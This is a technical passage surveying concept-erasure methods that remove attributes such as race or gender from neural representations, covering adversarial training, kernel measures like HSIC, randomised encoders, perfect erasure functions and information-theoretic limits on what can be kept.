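Real adversaries are weaker than the ideal one. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) measured the difference on tweets. One collection labelled each tweet as African American or Standard American English, as a proxy for the writer's race. Another contained tweets by 436 users of known gender and age. The encoder was a small recurrent network that reads a tweet word by word. It learned to predict either whether the tweet's emojis, which the researchers had deleted, were positive or negative, or whether the tweet mentioned another user.

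The data was balanced so that guessing gave 50 per cent accuracy on every label and the task label did not help predict the property. The encoders still picked up the properties. When the sentiment encoder was trained without an adversary, a classifier could predict race from its vectors with 64.5 per cent accuracy.

Adversarial training seemed to remove race from the vectors, but a classifier trained afterwards predicted it better than the adversary had. The adversary's accuracy fell to around 50 per cent and stayed there, and it was 49.0 per cent after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained the new classifier, which they called the attacker, on its vectors. The attacker had the same architecture and data as the adversary, but it reached 56.0 per cent. On vectors of 166,000 tweets not used to train the encoder, it reached 59.7 per cent. The table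 shows the same pattern for the other tasks and properties (all figures are percentages).

| Task | Property | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4, 64.7 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2, 81.5 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5, 75.6 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7, 72.5 |

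Adversarial training removed some of the information, and a good deal of it for race. But one could not tell from the adversary's own score how much remained.

Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, raising λ, and training several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy at recovering race from the sentiment encoder to 54.8 per cent, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the task. No setting worked best in every case, and none eliminated the leakage. When they made race correlate with sentiment in the training data, larger adversaries did worse. The attacker's accuracy was 60.6 per cent with the standard adversary and 69.4 per cent with one of 5,000 units.

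These networks were small, so we can infer little about later models from the exact figures. *Trade-offs and Guarantees* reports more favorable results for adversarial training, which was effective against attempts to infer the property and often gave the best trade-off among the methods compared. The lasting lesson of the 2018 experiment is that only a classifier trained after the encoder has stopped changing gives a fair measure of how much of the property is left.

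### Why a defeated adversary proves little

Elazar and Goldberg found that the encoder had not fully hidden race even in the tweets it trained on, which rules out overfitting as the explanation. They trained attackers on nine tenths of those tweets and tested them on the remaining tenth, where the attackers still scored between 58.1 and 64.3 per cent. They also found that the tweets attackers consistently classified correctly tended to contain rarer words. They suggest that training seldom adjusts the vectors of rare words, so those words keep their association with one group.

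The attacker found the pattern using the same architecture as the adversary, so the limits of a finite adversary can't be the whole explanation, though they may cause it to miss a pattern.

The encoder also keeps changing while the adversary trains. Suppose the encoder puts 1 in some coordinate for women and −1 for men, and the adversary learns to read it. The reversed gradient then pushes the women's value down and the men's up until they swap. The adversary still uses the old rule, so it is now wrong about everyone. By the time it learns the new rule, the encoder may have swapped the values back. The adversary's accuracy could then average 50 per cent over training, while an attacker who trains on the frozen vectors is always right. Training even rewards the encoder for these swaps, since L_adv is higher when the adversary is confidently wrong than when the vectors give it no information.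 Elazar and Goldberg tried two changes that should help the adversary keep up: restarting it from scratch at intervals, and letting it train for a while before its gradient reached the encoder. Neither improved the results, so the changing encoder probably isn't the full explanation either.

The deeper problem is that H(A) − L_adv is only a lower bound on the leakage, because the gap in the identity above is never negative. An adversary that does no better than guessing has a loss of at least one bit on balanced data. The bound is then at most zero, which tells us nothing because leakage is never negative for any Z. The attacker's 56 per cent accuracy proves that Z leaks at least 0.01 bits. Neither result gives an upper bound on the leakage, and training more attackers could only raise the lower bound.

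### Encoders that take random numbers as input

Elazar and Goldberg's encoder was deterministic, so the same tweet always produced the same vector. Tripathy and colleagues object that deterministic maps generally don't achieve the best trade-off between privacy and utility. Their encoder takes an extra input, u, which is a fresh draw of random numbers from a simple distribution:

Z = f(X, u)

Training hardly changes, because for any given draw of u the output is an ordinary function of the network's weights, and gradients pass through it as before. The loss for each input is an average over several draws.

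The uneven clusters, where 70 per cent of the women are at (1, 1), show what the extra input adds. Suppose the encoder outputs 1 for one of the men's two equal clusters and, with probability s, for the women at (1, 1), and otherwise outputs 0. Half of the men and 0.7s of the women then receive a 1. An adversary can exploit any difference between these shares, so training moves s towards 5/7, the value in the randomised map described earlier. If u is uniform between 0 and 1, the network can produce this probability by outputting 1 for the women at (1, 1) whenever u is below s. Without u, it must give everyone in a cluster the same output, so s must be 0 or 1, and both values leak gender. Noise lets an encoder divide one input's probability among several outputs, as well as move or merge inputs as a deterministic encoder can.

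Tripathy and colleagues describe two other ways to build such an encoder. If X and Z have only a few possible values, the encoder can be a table of probabilities that training adjusts directly. For continuous data, the encoder can use a network to compute the mean and covariance of a normal distribution for each X, then sample Z from that distribution.

Huang and colleagues tested whether training finds good randomised maps, using artificial data for which they could calculate the optimum. In one test, A and X were single bits that agreed three times in four. A fixed function can only keep, flip or discard X, so the best guess of A from its output is right either 75 or 50 per cent of the time. A map that flips X with probability D gives an accuracy of 0.75 − 0.5D, for any D up to one half. The learned maps came within about three percentage points of the theoretical best. In this case noise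 only adds the accuracies between 50 and 75 per cent, since at D = 0.5 the output is unrelated to X, just as it is when X is discarded.

Their second test shows that noise in the wrong form achieves little. X is normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ in two equally large groups, around μ in one and −μ in the other. If the map only adds normal noise with variance D, the best guesser is right with probability

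Φ(μ / √(σ² + D))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This stays above one half however large D is. Yet the absolute value of X has exactly the same distribution in both groups, so a fixed function that drops the sign erases the property perfectly. Randomness is useful here only if the map can fit it to the data.

Bertran, Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Learned Representations for Information Obfuscation and Inference*, applied noise-fed encoders to photographs of faces. Their network takes in random numbers partway through and outputs another image, so existing recognition software can still process the result. In their workshop paper, they hid whether a person was smiling while keeping the person's gender recognisable. Accuracy at detecting the expression fell from 93.3 to 54.0 per cent for men and from 92.0 to 60.0 per cent for women,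 while gender detection stayed above 91 per cent for both. The slides for the 2019 paper list "reliance on adversary as a proxy for information" among the method's limitations. Random numbers widen the choice of maps, but the method still needs an adversary to test the result. Huang and colleagues could check their maps against the best possible guesser only because they had generated the data themselves.

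### Replacing the adversary with a formula

Kernel methods avoid adversarial training by computing a measure of dependence directly. Two variables are independent exactly when every function of one has zero covariance with every function of the other. LEACE ensures this only for linear functions of the representation. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures covariance over a huge family of smooth functions at once. In the evenly split four-cluster example, it detects the dependence through the product of the coordinates, which LEACE misses.

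The calculation starts from a kernel, a formula for how similar two points are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / σ²)

which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For n samples, one fills a matrix K_Z with the similarities between their representations and another, K_A, with the similarities between their property labels. Then

HSIC = (1/n²) trace(K_Z C K_A C)

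where C is a matrix that subtracts averages. The result is large when samples with similar representations tend to share the property. An encoder can minimise it by ordinary gradient descent, with no opponent to chase.

With a Gaussian kernel, HSIC is zero for a whole population only if the variables are independent, but small values above zero are harder to interpret. Simai and colleagues prove that HSIC does not determine mutual information. Multiplying every Z by a tiny number leaves the mutual information unchanged but drives HSIC towards zero, because all the points become similar. They use this to criticise methods that maximise HSIC to preserve information, but it also means that a network could lower an HSIC penalty by shrinking its output. Setting σ to the median distance between the points, as they do in a simulation, stops shrinking from lowering the penalty. It doesn't help if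 gender alternates in strips much narrower than σ, since no smooth function of Z can follow them. HSIC is limited to smooth functions because some jagged function would always covary with the property in a finite sample, even if Z and the property were independent.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* builds an eraser on HSIC. Earlier kernel methods computed many nonlinear functions of X and then erased the property linearly from those. This defeats any probe that is linear in the same functions, but not one that combines them nonlinearly. Obliviator instead measures the dependence between the property A and the encoder's output Z, and it alternates between two steps. First, an encoder learns to lower HSIC(Z, A) while keeping HSIC high between Z and the original representation, the current input and, if available, the task label. Then the method finds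 functions of Z that covary strongly with those three but not at all with the property, and these become the input to the next encoder. The second step is meant to make useful information easier for the next encoder to use, since an encoder that optimises a single total tends to lose whatever contributes little to it. The number of coordinates can change along the way, and Avitan and colleagues point out that the result then can't be put back into the model that produced X.

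*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* combines a nonlinear measure with a linear map. Its method, LEOPARD, learns a perpendicular projection that makes the groups' distributions as alike as possible. It measures the difference by the squared maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD² = (average similarity among women) + (average similarity among men) − 2 × (average similarity between women and men)

With a Gaussian kernel, this is zero only if the distributions are identical. For a property with two values, HSIC is a fixed multiple of MMD², just as the covariance in the LEACE proof was a fixed multiple of the difference between the averages. The main difference from Obliviator is therefore the map. A projection with r dimensions leaves distances within those dimensions unchanged and has far fewer weights to fit than a deep network. The user has to choose r, and no value is best for all data. Training only brings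 the distributions close and may leave small differences in the averages, so one version of the method applies a LEACE projection first. The projection can succeed on the evenly split clusters by keeping either coordinate, but it has the same weakness as every linear map when one group varies more in every direction.

Methods based on rate-distortion theory use the rate of a set of vectors instead of comparing distributions. The rate is the number of bits needed to store the vectors to a given precision, and it grows as they spread out. FaRM (2022) trains a network to spread out the vectors within each group, so that having the same property no longer makes two vectors similar. KRaM (2023) extends this to properties measured on a scale by using a kernel that measures how similar two inputs are in the property. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* objects that both methods learn invertible functions,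 which training makes only nearly non-invertible. This objection is serious because an invertible map leaves I(Z;A) equal to I(X;A), so all the information about the property remains, however thoroughly the map scatters it.

### Small steps along the data

MANCE, a method by Avitan and colleagues (including Elazar and Goldberg), again uses trained probes, but edits vectors in small steps after the network has computed them. The researchers assume that the vectors a network computes for real inputs lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the surrounding space. An edit that moves a vector away from this surface makes it unlike any that real inputs produce, and they expect such edits to damage other information.

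In each round, MANCE edits every vector as follows:

1. It takes the gradient of a nonlinear probe's prediction, the direction in which a small move changes that prediction fastest.
2. It finds the nearest neighbours among the original, unedited vectors and computes the few directions in which those neighbours vary most.
3. It keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along these directions, giving more weight to those in which the neighbours vary more.
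4. It reduces the vector's component along the resulting direction, and limits the move to a set fraction of the average distance to the neighbours.

Every eight rounds, the method trains a new probe from scratch on the edited vectors, because removing the most obvious signal can expose a weaker one. This builds the lesson of 2018 into the method. The fullest version, MANCE++, applies LEACE and CovMatch first, so the probes start with what those leave behind. But the last probe's failure, like an adversary's, doesn't set an upper limit on the leakage.

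### The conditional autoencoder

Simai and colleagues try to supply the missing theory. Their encoder computes Z from X alone. A decoder then receives both Z and the true value of A and tries to rebuild X. The two networks jointly minimise

average of ‖X − decoder(Z, A)‖² + λ · HSIC(Z, A)

Because the decoder receives A directly, storing A in Z doesn't help reconstruction, but the encoder still has to store everything else the decoder needs. The second term penalises any trace of A that remains in Z. Training uses no task labels, and the trained encoder doesn't need gender as an input.

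Their main theorem concerns the ideal case. If the decoder rebuilds X exactly, and Z and A are independent, then

I(Z;X) = H(X|A)

H(X|A) is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known, and no deterministic map that erases A perfectly can keep more information about X than this. In the evenly split four-cluster example, X carries two bits and H(X|A) is one bit. The encoder can output the first coordinate, and the decoder can then rebuild every point by setting the second coordinate equal to the first for women and to its opposite for men.

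The decoder can also change the property by rebuilding X with the other value of A. A woman at (1, 1) would become a man at (1, −1). But an encoder that kept the second coordinate would satisfy the theorem just as well, and would turn the same woman into a man at (−1, 1). The data don't determine which man is her counterpart, and Simai and colleagues need an extra assumption to rule out such symmetries.

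A trained network meets neither condition of the theorem exactly, so they also prove a result for imperfect reconstruction. Suppose X is built from A and a remainder U, everything in X apart from the property. If recovering U from X magnifies any error in X by at most a factor of L, then the average squared error in recovering U from Z and A is at most L² times the reconstruction error. This bound doesn't require independence, so it covers only what Z preserves. They prove no corresponding bound on leakage when HSIC is small but nonzero, so their evidence that the networks erase gender is again that fresh probes fail to recover it. On BERT's representations of the biographies, gender accuracy fell to about 56 per cent, which they describe as roughly chance, while profession accuracy was about 74 per cent.

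The theory assumes that X = f(U, A), where U is independent of A and f never sends two different pairs to the same X. This guarantees that an encoder can achieve both exact reconstruction and independence, by recovering U and outputting it. The equation I(Z;X) = H(X|A) follows from those two conditions alone, so it doesn't depend on the assumption. In the biographies, the assumption can't be literally true if U contains everything except gender, because U then includes profession, which is correlated with gender. Simai and colleagues themselves call the assumption idealised.

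Simai and colleagues tested a violation of this assumption in a simulation. U had three normally distributed coordinates, and the property had four values whose dependence on the first coordinate ranged from none to complete. At every level of dependence, a probe for the property stayed near the 25 per cent accuracy expected from guessing. The other two coordinates of U remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the first became gradually harder to recover as the dependence grew. Simai and colleagues conclude that small violations do little harm. But the simulation is a mild test, because only one coordinate depends on the property and that coordinate is continuous. Even if the property is the quartile that the coordinate falls into, a fixed function can keep each value's rank within its quartile, which is independent of the quartile.

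With the uneven clusters, no deterministic encoder can both erase gender and let the decoder rebuild X. To rebuild X, the decoder needs Z to distinguish the two clusters within each gender. A deterministic Z would then split the women 70 to 30 and the men 50 to 50, so it could not be independent of gender. With a large λ the encoder merges all four clusters, and with a small λ it leaks gender. The paper's definition of perfect nonlinear guardedness requires only that no deterministic map with perfect erasure keeps more information. On these data, an encoder that outputs the same constant for everyone meets that definition while keeping no information. The randomised map with probability 5/7 erases gender just as completely and keeps 0.70 bits.

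## The case for randomised maps that make the property independent

Even with only three vectors, a deterministic map may be unable to hide the group without discarding all other information. Suppose the two groups are equally common, group 0 has a single vector, a, and group 1 has two equally likely vectors, b and c. A deterministic map gives everyone in group 0 the same output. To hide the group, it must give everyone in group 1 that output too, so the output carries no information about which of the three vectors went in.

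A map that flips coins can do better. It sends b to z₁ and c to z₂, and for each member of group 0 it flips a fair coin to choose between z₁ and z₂. Each group then receives each output half the time, so the erasure is perfect. Yet Z still carries information about X, because z₁ rules out c and z₂ rules out b. The amount is

I(Z;X) = H(Z) − H(Z|X) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits

H(Z) is one bit because the two outputs are equally likely. H(Z|X) is half a bit because the output is uncertain only for members of group 0, who make up half the population.

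Such maps are calculated rather than trained, and the proof that they hide the property does not depend on any probe failing to detect it. However, building one requires knowing how likely each vector is in each group.

### The most that can survive

Perfect erasure puts a ceiling on utility. The proof, which *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives in full, splits the information that Z carries about X and A together in two ways:

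I(Z;X) + I(Z;A|X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A)

The map uses only X and its own random numbers, so for a given X the output has nothing to do with A, and I(Z;A|X) = 0. Perfect erasure means that I(Z;A) = 0. That leaves

I(Z;X) = I(Z;X|A) = H(X|A) − H(X|Z,A) ≤ H(X|A)

So the ceiling of H(X|A) that Simai and colleagues used for deterministic maps also holds for randomised maps. The coin-flipping map reaches this ceiling in the three-vector example, where the entropy of X is 0 bits in group 0 and 1 bit in group 1, or 0.5 bits on average.

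A map reaches the ceiling exactly when H(X|Z,A) = 0, meaning that anyone who knows both Z and A can work out X. This is good for utility but less good for privacy more broadly. If a hospital uses such a map to remove sex from patient vectors before releasing them, someone who already knows a patient's sex can recover that patient's original vector exactly.

Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, also cover maps that leak. A map that keeps u bits must leak at least u − H(X|A) bits, and the best such map never has to leak more than u · I(X;A)/H(X). The three-vector example attains the lower of these two limits. Suppose the map releases X itself with probability λ and the coin-flip output otherwise, and marks which it has done. It then keeps 0.5 + λ bits and leaks λ. One bit of utility costs half a bit of leakage, whereas the upper limit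 is 0.67 bits. (*Fundamental Limits* describes the upper limit as the smallest possible leakage once some is allowed, which this example contradicts.)

### When a fixed function reaches the ceiling

Suppose that X determines A, so each vector occurs in only one group. A deterministic map that reaches the ceiling can't merge two vectors from the same group, because Z and A would then not determine X, so it can only relabel the vectors within each group. The output probabilities in a group are therefore the probabilities of its vectors, perhaps in a different order. Perfect erasure requires the same output probabilities in every group, so the groups' lists of probabilities must be permutations of one another.

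Conversely, if the lists match, a fixed function can reach the ceiling by pairing off vectors with equal probabilities and giving each pair the same output. The lists match for the four evenly split clusters, where both genders have (0.5, 0.5). They differ in the three-vector example, where they are (1) and (0.5, 0.5), and in the uneven clusters, where they are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5), so no fixed function can reach the ceiling in either case.

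Real data will rarely satisfy the permutation condition exactly. Suppose a collection has 100 men and 101 women, each with a different vector. If k men and m women share an output, that output is equally likely in both groups only when k/100 = m/101. Since k and m are whole numbers, this holds only if they are both zero or include everyone. A fixed function that erases gender exactly must therefore merge all 201 vectors. But a fixed function that pairs 100 of the women with the 100 men, and gives the last woman any of the existing outputs, leaks only about a thousandth of a bit. So even when exact erasure at the ceiling needs randomness, a fixed function can still do well if a little leakage is acceptable.

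### Cutting up an interval

When X determines A, a randomised map can reach the ceiling for any lists of probabilities. This follows from the functional representation lemma, an older result in information theory. The lemma is that for any variables A and X, there is a variable Z, independent of A, such that A and Z together determine X.

The proof is a construction. For each group, divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each of the group's vectors, with each segment's length equal to its vector's probability within the group. To erase a vector, find its segment, choose a point in it uniformly at random, and release the point's position as Z.

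In each group, the probability of landing in a vector's segment equals the segment's length, and the point is uniform within the segment. The point is therefore uniform over the whole interval in every group, so it is independent of A. Someone who knows the group can recover the vector by finding which of the group's segments contains the point.

The exact position contains more detail than anyone needs. One can instead overlay the groups' intervals, cut at every boundary, and release only the piece containing the point. For the uneven clusters, the women's interval has a boundary at 0.7 and the men's at 0.5, so there are three pieces. The table gives the probability of each output.

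| Vector | Piece 0 to 0.5 | Piece 0.5 to 0.7 | Piece 0.7 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women at (1, 1) | 5/7 | 2/7 | 0 |
| Women at (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Men at (−1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Men at (1, −1) | 0 | 2/5 | 3/5 |

Women and men both receive the three outputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The map keeps 0.94 bits, which is the upper limit. Without the third output, the earlier map kept only 0.70 bits.

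If n vectors belong to k groups and no vector occurs in two groups, there are at most n − k + 1 pieces. *New Privacy Mechanism Design With Direct Access to the Private Data* (Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2023) states the lemma for the general case, where groups may share vectors, with a limit of k(n − 1) + 1 outputs. But a shared vector has a segment in each group's interval, so the map then needs both the vector and the label to select the segment from which to draw the point. Its utility also falls below the ceiling by I(Z;A|X), the information Z adds about the label when X is already known.

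This loss can't exceed H(A|X), which is at most one bit for a property with two values. *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems* (2017) gives a more elaborate construction that limits the loss to log₂(I(X;A) + 1) + 4 bits. This bound doesn't help for gender, because it is always at least 4 bits and the simple construction loses at most one. It is useful for properties with many values, such as a person's identity, where H(A|X) could be much larger.

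The lemma does not specify the order of the segments. Every order keeps H(X|A) bits, but the order affects what Z can be used for. If the segments for nurses come first in both intervals, female nurses will mostly share outputs with male nurses, and a classifier can still predict much of the profession from Z. If the order is random, a female nurse may share an output with a male surgeon, so recovering the profession from Z requires knowing the person's gender.

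### Perfect erasure functions

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* brought this approach to neural representations under the name perfect erasure functions (PEF). The method assumes finitely many vectors, each in only one group. If the groups' lists of probabilities match, PEF uses a fixed function to pair off the vectors. If they don't, it chooses a distribution Q and makes every group's outputs follow it.

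To do this it needs a coupling of each group's distribution, Pᵢ, with Q. A coupling is a table of probabilities with a row for each vector and a column for each output, in which the rows add up to the probabilities in Pᵢ and the columns to those in Q. When PEF receives a vector x from group i, it looks up the row for x and draws an output z with probability

(entry for x and z) / Pᵢ(x)

Since the columns add up to Q in every group's table, Z is independent of A. The utility depends on the tables' entropies. If pᵢ is the share of group i in the population and Γᵢ its coupling,

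I(Z;X) = Σ pᵢ [H(Q) + H(Pᵢ) − H(Γᵢ)]

For a given Q, the best coupling is therefore the one with the lowest entropy, which concentrates the probability in as few large entries as the row and column totals allow. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. PEF uses a greedy algorithm that comes within 0.53 bits of the minimum entropy. At each step, it takes the largest remaining row and column totals, enters the smaller of the two in the cell where that row and column meet, and subtracts that amount from both totals.

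The uneven clusters show how it works. The women's distribution is (0.7, 0.3), and Q can be the men's distribution, (0.5, 0.5).

1. The largest totals are 0.7 and 0.5, so the algorithm enters 0.5. The row for women at (1, 1) has 0.2 left and the first column is full.
2. The largest totals are now 0.3 and 0.5. It enters 0.3, which completes the row for women at (−1, −1).
3. It enters the last 0.2 where the first row meets the second column.

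A woman at (1, 1) then receives the first output with probability 0.5/0.7 = 5/7. This is the earlier two-output map.

### What the choice of output distribution restricts

The paper concludes that the ceiling cannot be reached when the groups' lists differ. PEF's own procedure gives a counterexample in the three-vector case. If Q is group 1's distribution, (0.5, 0.5), the coupling for group 1 sends b and c to separate outputs, and the coupling for group 0 splits a evenly between those outputs. This is the coin-flipping map, which reaches the ceiling of 0.5 bits.

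The mistake comes from applying a condition for deterministic maps to randomised ones. According to the paper's proof, a map at the ceiling must be one-to-one within each group, which is true if the map is a function. A randomised map can send one vector to several possible outputs and still let someone who knows the group recover X, as long as it never gives two different vectors in the same group the same output.

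Each probability in each group's list must therefore be the sum of some of the probabilities in Q, with none used twice for the same group. In the three-vector example, group 1's own distribution meets this requirement, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. In the uneven clusters, neither group's distribution does, because 0.7 cannot be made from two halves, nor 0.5 from 0.7 and 0.3.

The only candidates PEF considers for Q are each group's own distribution and the result of a Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses earlier results to choose what to try next. In the uneven clusters, the women's distribution gives 0.64 bits and the men's gives 0.70. The interval construction gives Q = (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and 0.94 bits. A search could find this Q only if it allowed a third output. The paper leaves the best Q for unequal groups as an open problem, but under its assumptions the functional representation lemma solves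 it. The best Q consists of the lengths of the pieces formed by laying the intervals on top of one another.

The greedy algorithm had already produced those three numbers, as the entries 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in its table. PEF releases only the column in which the draw falls. It would reach the ceiling if it released the cell instead and drew from the men's columns in the same way as from the women's rows. More generally, *Information Spectrum Converse for Minimum Entropy Couplings and Functional Representations* (2023) explains that finding the lowest-entropy choice of the lemma's variable Z is a minimum entropy coupling problem. The coupling is between the groups' distributions, with no separate Q to choose.

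### Tests on synthetic data and text embeddings

The researchers first tested PEF on artificial data with known probabilities. They generated a finite set of three-dimensional vectors for each of two groups, assigned probabilities to them, and drew 10,000 samples per group. They estimated leakage by training a classifier to predict the group from Z, and utility by training another to predict which original vector Z came from.

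INLP and LEACE kept much of the information about X but leaked the group, as did DCA, which directly optimises the trade-off between leakage and utility. FaRM and KRaM hid the group well but lost much of the other information, and their outputs collapse into a small region in the paper's plots. PEF hid the group completely in every setting. It reached the ceiling when the groups' lists of probabilities matched but fell short when they differed, though Bayesian optimisation helped slightly in that case. Given the argument above, at least part of that shortfall comes from the choice of Q rather than the data.

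These tests favour PEF because they give it the true distributions. With real vectors, PEF has to estimate them. The researchers did this with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability around each observed vector and adds up the bumps. They removed gender from GloVe word vectors and religion from vectors of online comments produced by OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The paper calls the comment vectors GPT-4 representations. Because mutual information with X is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, they measured utility by how accurately a neural network could reconstruct X from Z.

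On both datasets, PEF leaked much less than the other methods and had about the same utility as FaRM, KRaM and DCA. The researchers then trained classifiers on the erased comment vectors to predict how toxic each comment was. PEF gave the best balance of the methods tested, with scores that depended much less on religion and only slightly larger errors. Bayesian optimisation did not improve on the groups' own distributions for these vectors, as one would expect in 3,072 dimensions.

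The results are encouraging, but PEF's erasure is perfect only for the distributions it is given. On the GloVe vectors, the version with Bayesian optimisation hid gender slightly better than the version without it, so at least one of them leaked some information. Errors in the estimated probabilities cause leakage. If b and c in the three-vector example are really 60 and 40 per cent of group 1, the outputs no longer balance, and the best guesser is right 55 per cent of the time.

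New inputs are a harder problem. The assumption that no vector occurs in two groups almost always holds in a finite sample, because two texts seldom have identical vectors. Under this assumption, PEF can look up a vector's group in the labelled collection and apply the right coupling. The vector of a new text isn't in the collection, so the map would have to infer the group from the vector before hiding that group. This problem doesn't arise for a fixed collection, such as a set of word vectors or a hospital's archive.

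### When groups share vectors

A biography that gives little hint of gender could belong to a man or a woman. If the same vector can occur in both groups, a map given only X can't use a different interval for each group.

Shared vectors don't always cause a loss. Asoodeh, Alajaji and Linder (2015) give an example equivalent to this one in *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy*. Some biographies reveal the person's gender through pronouns. The rest don't reveal it at all, and these are equally common for women and men. If X records only "woman", "man" or "unclear", a fixed function that reports whether X is unclear erases gender perfectly and reaches the ceiling.

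Rassouli and Gündüz give a condition for the general case. Let M be a matrix with a column for each vector, listing the probability of each value of A given that vector. Let p be the distribution of X, and let p_z be the distribution of X given the output z. The distribution of A is Mp before anyone sees the output and Mp_z afterwards. Perfect erasure requires the two to be equal for every output, so

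M(p − p_z) = 0

The difference p − p_z must therefore lie in the null space of M, the set of vectors that M sends to zero. If the null space contains only the zero vector, then p_z = p for every output, and Z carries no information about X. If it also contains a nonzero vector, shifting p slightly in that direction for one output and slightly in the opposite direction for another gives a Z that carries some information about X.

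Perfect erasure can therefore keep some information if and only if the columns of M are linearly dependent, a condition that Asoodeh and colleagues trace to work by Berger and Yeung in 1989. This condition always holds when there are more vectors than values of the property. It fails when X has only two values and depends on A, so even a randomised map can't keep any information in that case.

Calmon and colleagues turn the condition into a simple recipe. Find a function f(x) that is not zero everywhere but whose average is zero in every group. Then output 1 with probability

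1/2 + ε f(x)

and otherwise 2, with ε small enough to keep every probability between 0 and 1. In each group the average probability of a 1 is exactly one half, so the output is independent of A. For the three vectors, f can be 0 at a, 1 at b and −1 at c. With ε = 1/2, the recipe gives the coin-flipping map. It can never keep more than one bit, however, because it has only two outputs.

When the condition fails, a map can sometimes get close to perfect erasure by processing many items together. Calmon and colleagues prove that, for n independent items, the lowest attainable ratio of leakage to utility is at most δⁿ, where δ, between 0 and 1, measures the weakest dependence between X and A. If A and X are evenly distributed bits that agree three times in four, δ is 1/4. With five such items, a map can release whether the number of ones among the five X bits is odd. This gives one full bit of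 information about X and leaks only 0.0007 bits about the five values of A, but hardly anyone has a use for that particular bit.

### The best map by linear programming

Rassouli and Gündüz also show how to find the best map. Each output z must leave X with a distribution p_z that satisfies Mp_z = Mp. The distributions that satisfy this equation form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Since the utility is H(X) − H(X|Z), maximising it means minimising the remaining entropy, H(X|Z). Entropy is concave, so a mixture of two distributions has at least their average entropy. One can therefore replace any p_z in the interior with a mixture of corners without losing utility.

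Once the corners and their entropies are listed, the remaining problem is to choose how often to use each corner so that the corners average out to p and the average entropy is as low as possible. The objective and the constraints are linear in these frequencies, so standard software can solve the problem.

Their worked example has four vectors with 1.75 bits of entropy. The table recasts the property as gender, and its last three columns give the optimal map.

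| Vector | Probability | Share of women | Output z₁ | Output z₂ | Output z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/2 | 30% | 0.942 | 0.058 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1/4 | 80% | 0.907 | 0 | 0.093 |
| x₃ | 1/8 | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₄ | 1/8 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Overall, 46.25 per cent of people are women, and the share must be the same for every output. Each corner mixes two vectors, one with a share of women below 46.25 per cent and one with a share above it. Of the six possible pairs, x₁ with x₄ has both shares too low and x₂ with x₃ has both too high. The other four pairs work, in these proportions:

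- x₁ and x₂, 67.5 to 32.5, with entropy 0.910
- x₁ and x₃, 18.75 to 81.25, with entropy 0.696
- x₂ and x₄, 15.6 to 84.4, with entropy 0.625
- x₃ and x₄, 62.5 to 37.5, with entropy 0.954

The optimal map uses the first pair 69.8 per cent of the time, the second 15.4 per cent, the third 14.8 per cent and the last never. Averaging the entropies gives H(X|Z) = 0.835 bits, so the map keeps 1.75 − 0.835 = 0.915 bits. (Rassouli and Gündüz print 0.8437 and 0.9063, probably because two digits of 0.8347 were swapped.) The upper limit, H(X|A), is 1.62 bits, so here the overlap between the groups holds the map about 0.7 bits below it.

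A fixed function can keep no information in this example. If it has more than one output, each output comes from some but not all of the four vectors, and independence requires that women make up 46.25 per cent of that subset. The table pairs each of the 14 possible subsets with the subset that contains the remaining vectors.

| Subset | Share of women | Remaining vectors | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
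| x₁ | 30.0% | x₂, x₃, x₄ | 62.5% |
| x₂ | 80.0% | x₁, x₃, x₄ | 35.0% |
| x₃ | 50.0% | x₁, x₂, x₄ | 45.7% |
| x₄ | 40.0% | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 47.1% |
| x₁, x₂ | 46.7% | x₃, x₄ | 45.0% |
| x₁, x₃ | 34.0% | x₂, x₄ | 66.7% |
| x₁, x₄ | 32.0% | x₂, x₃ | 70.0% |

None of the shares is 46.25 per cent, so every fixed function with more than one output leaks. But the function in the fifth row, which separates x₁ and x₂ from x₃ and x₄, keeps 0.81 bits and leaks only 0.00015. Randomness adds about a tenth of a bit of utility here and removes a leak that few attackers could exploit. Whether that is worth the trouble depends on whether someone needs exactly zero leakage.

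The linear program also gives a more general argument for randomised maps. A corner never mixes more vectors than the rank of M, the number of linearly independent columns, which is at most the number of values of A. For gender, each output therefore leaves at most two candidates for X, or at most one bit of uncertainty. This explains a bound that Zamani and Skoglund (2024), in *Extended Functional Representation Lemma*, quote from Rassouli and Gündüz's work: a randomised map can always keep at least H(X) − log₂(rank of M) bits. If X takes a thousand equally likely values, it carries 9.97 bits, and a randomised map can erase gender perfectly while losing at most one of them. Fixed functions have no such guarantee, as the example of 100 men and 101 women showed.

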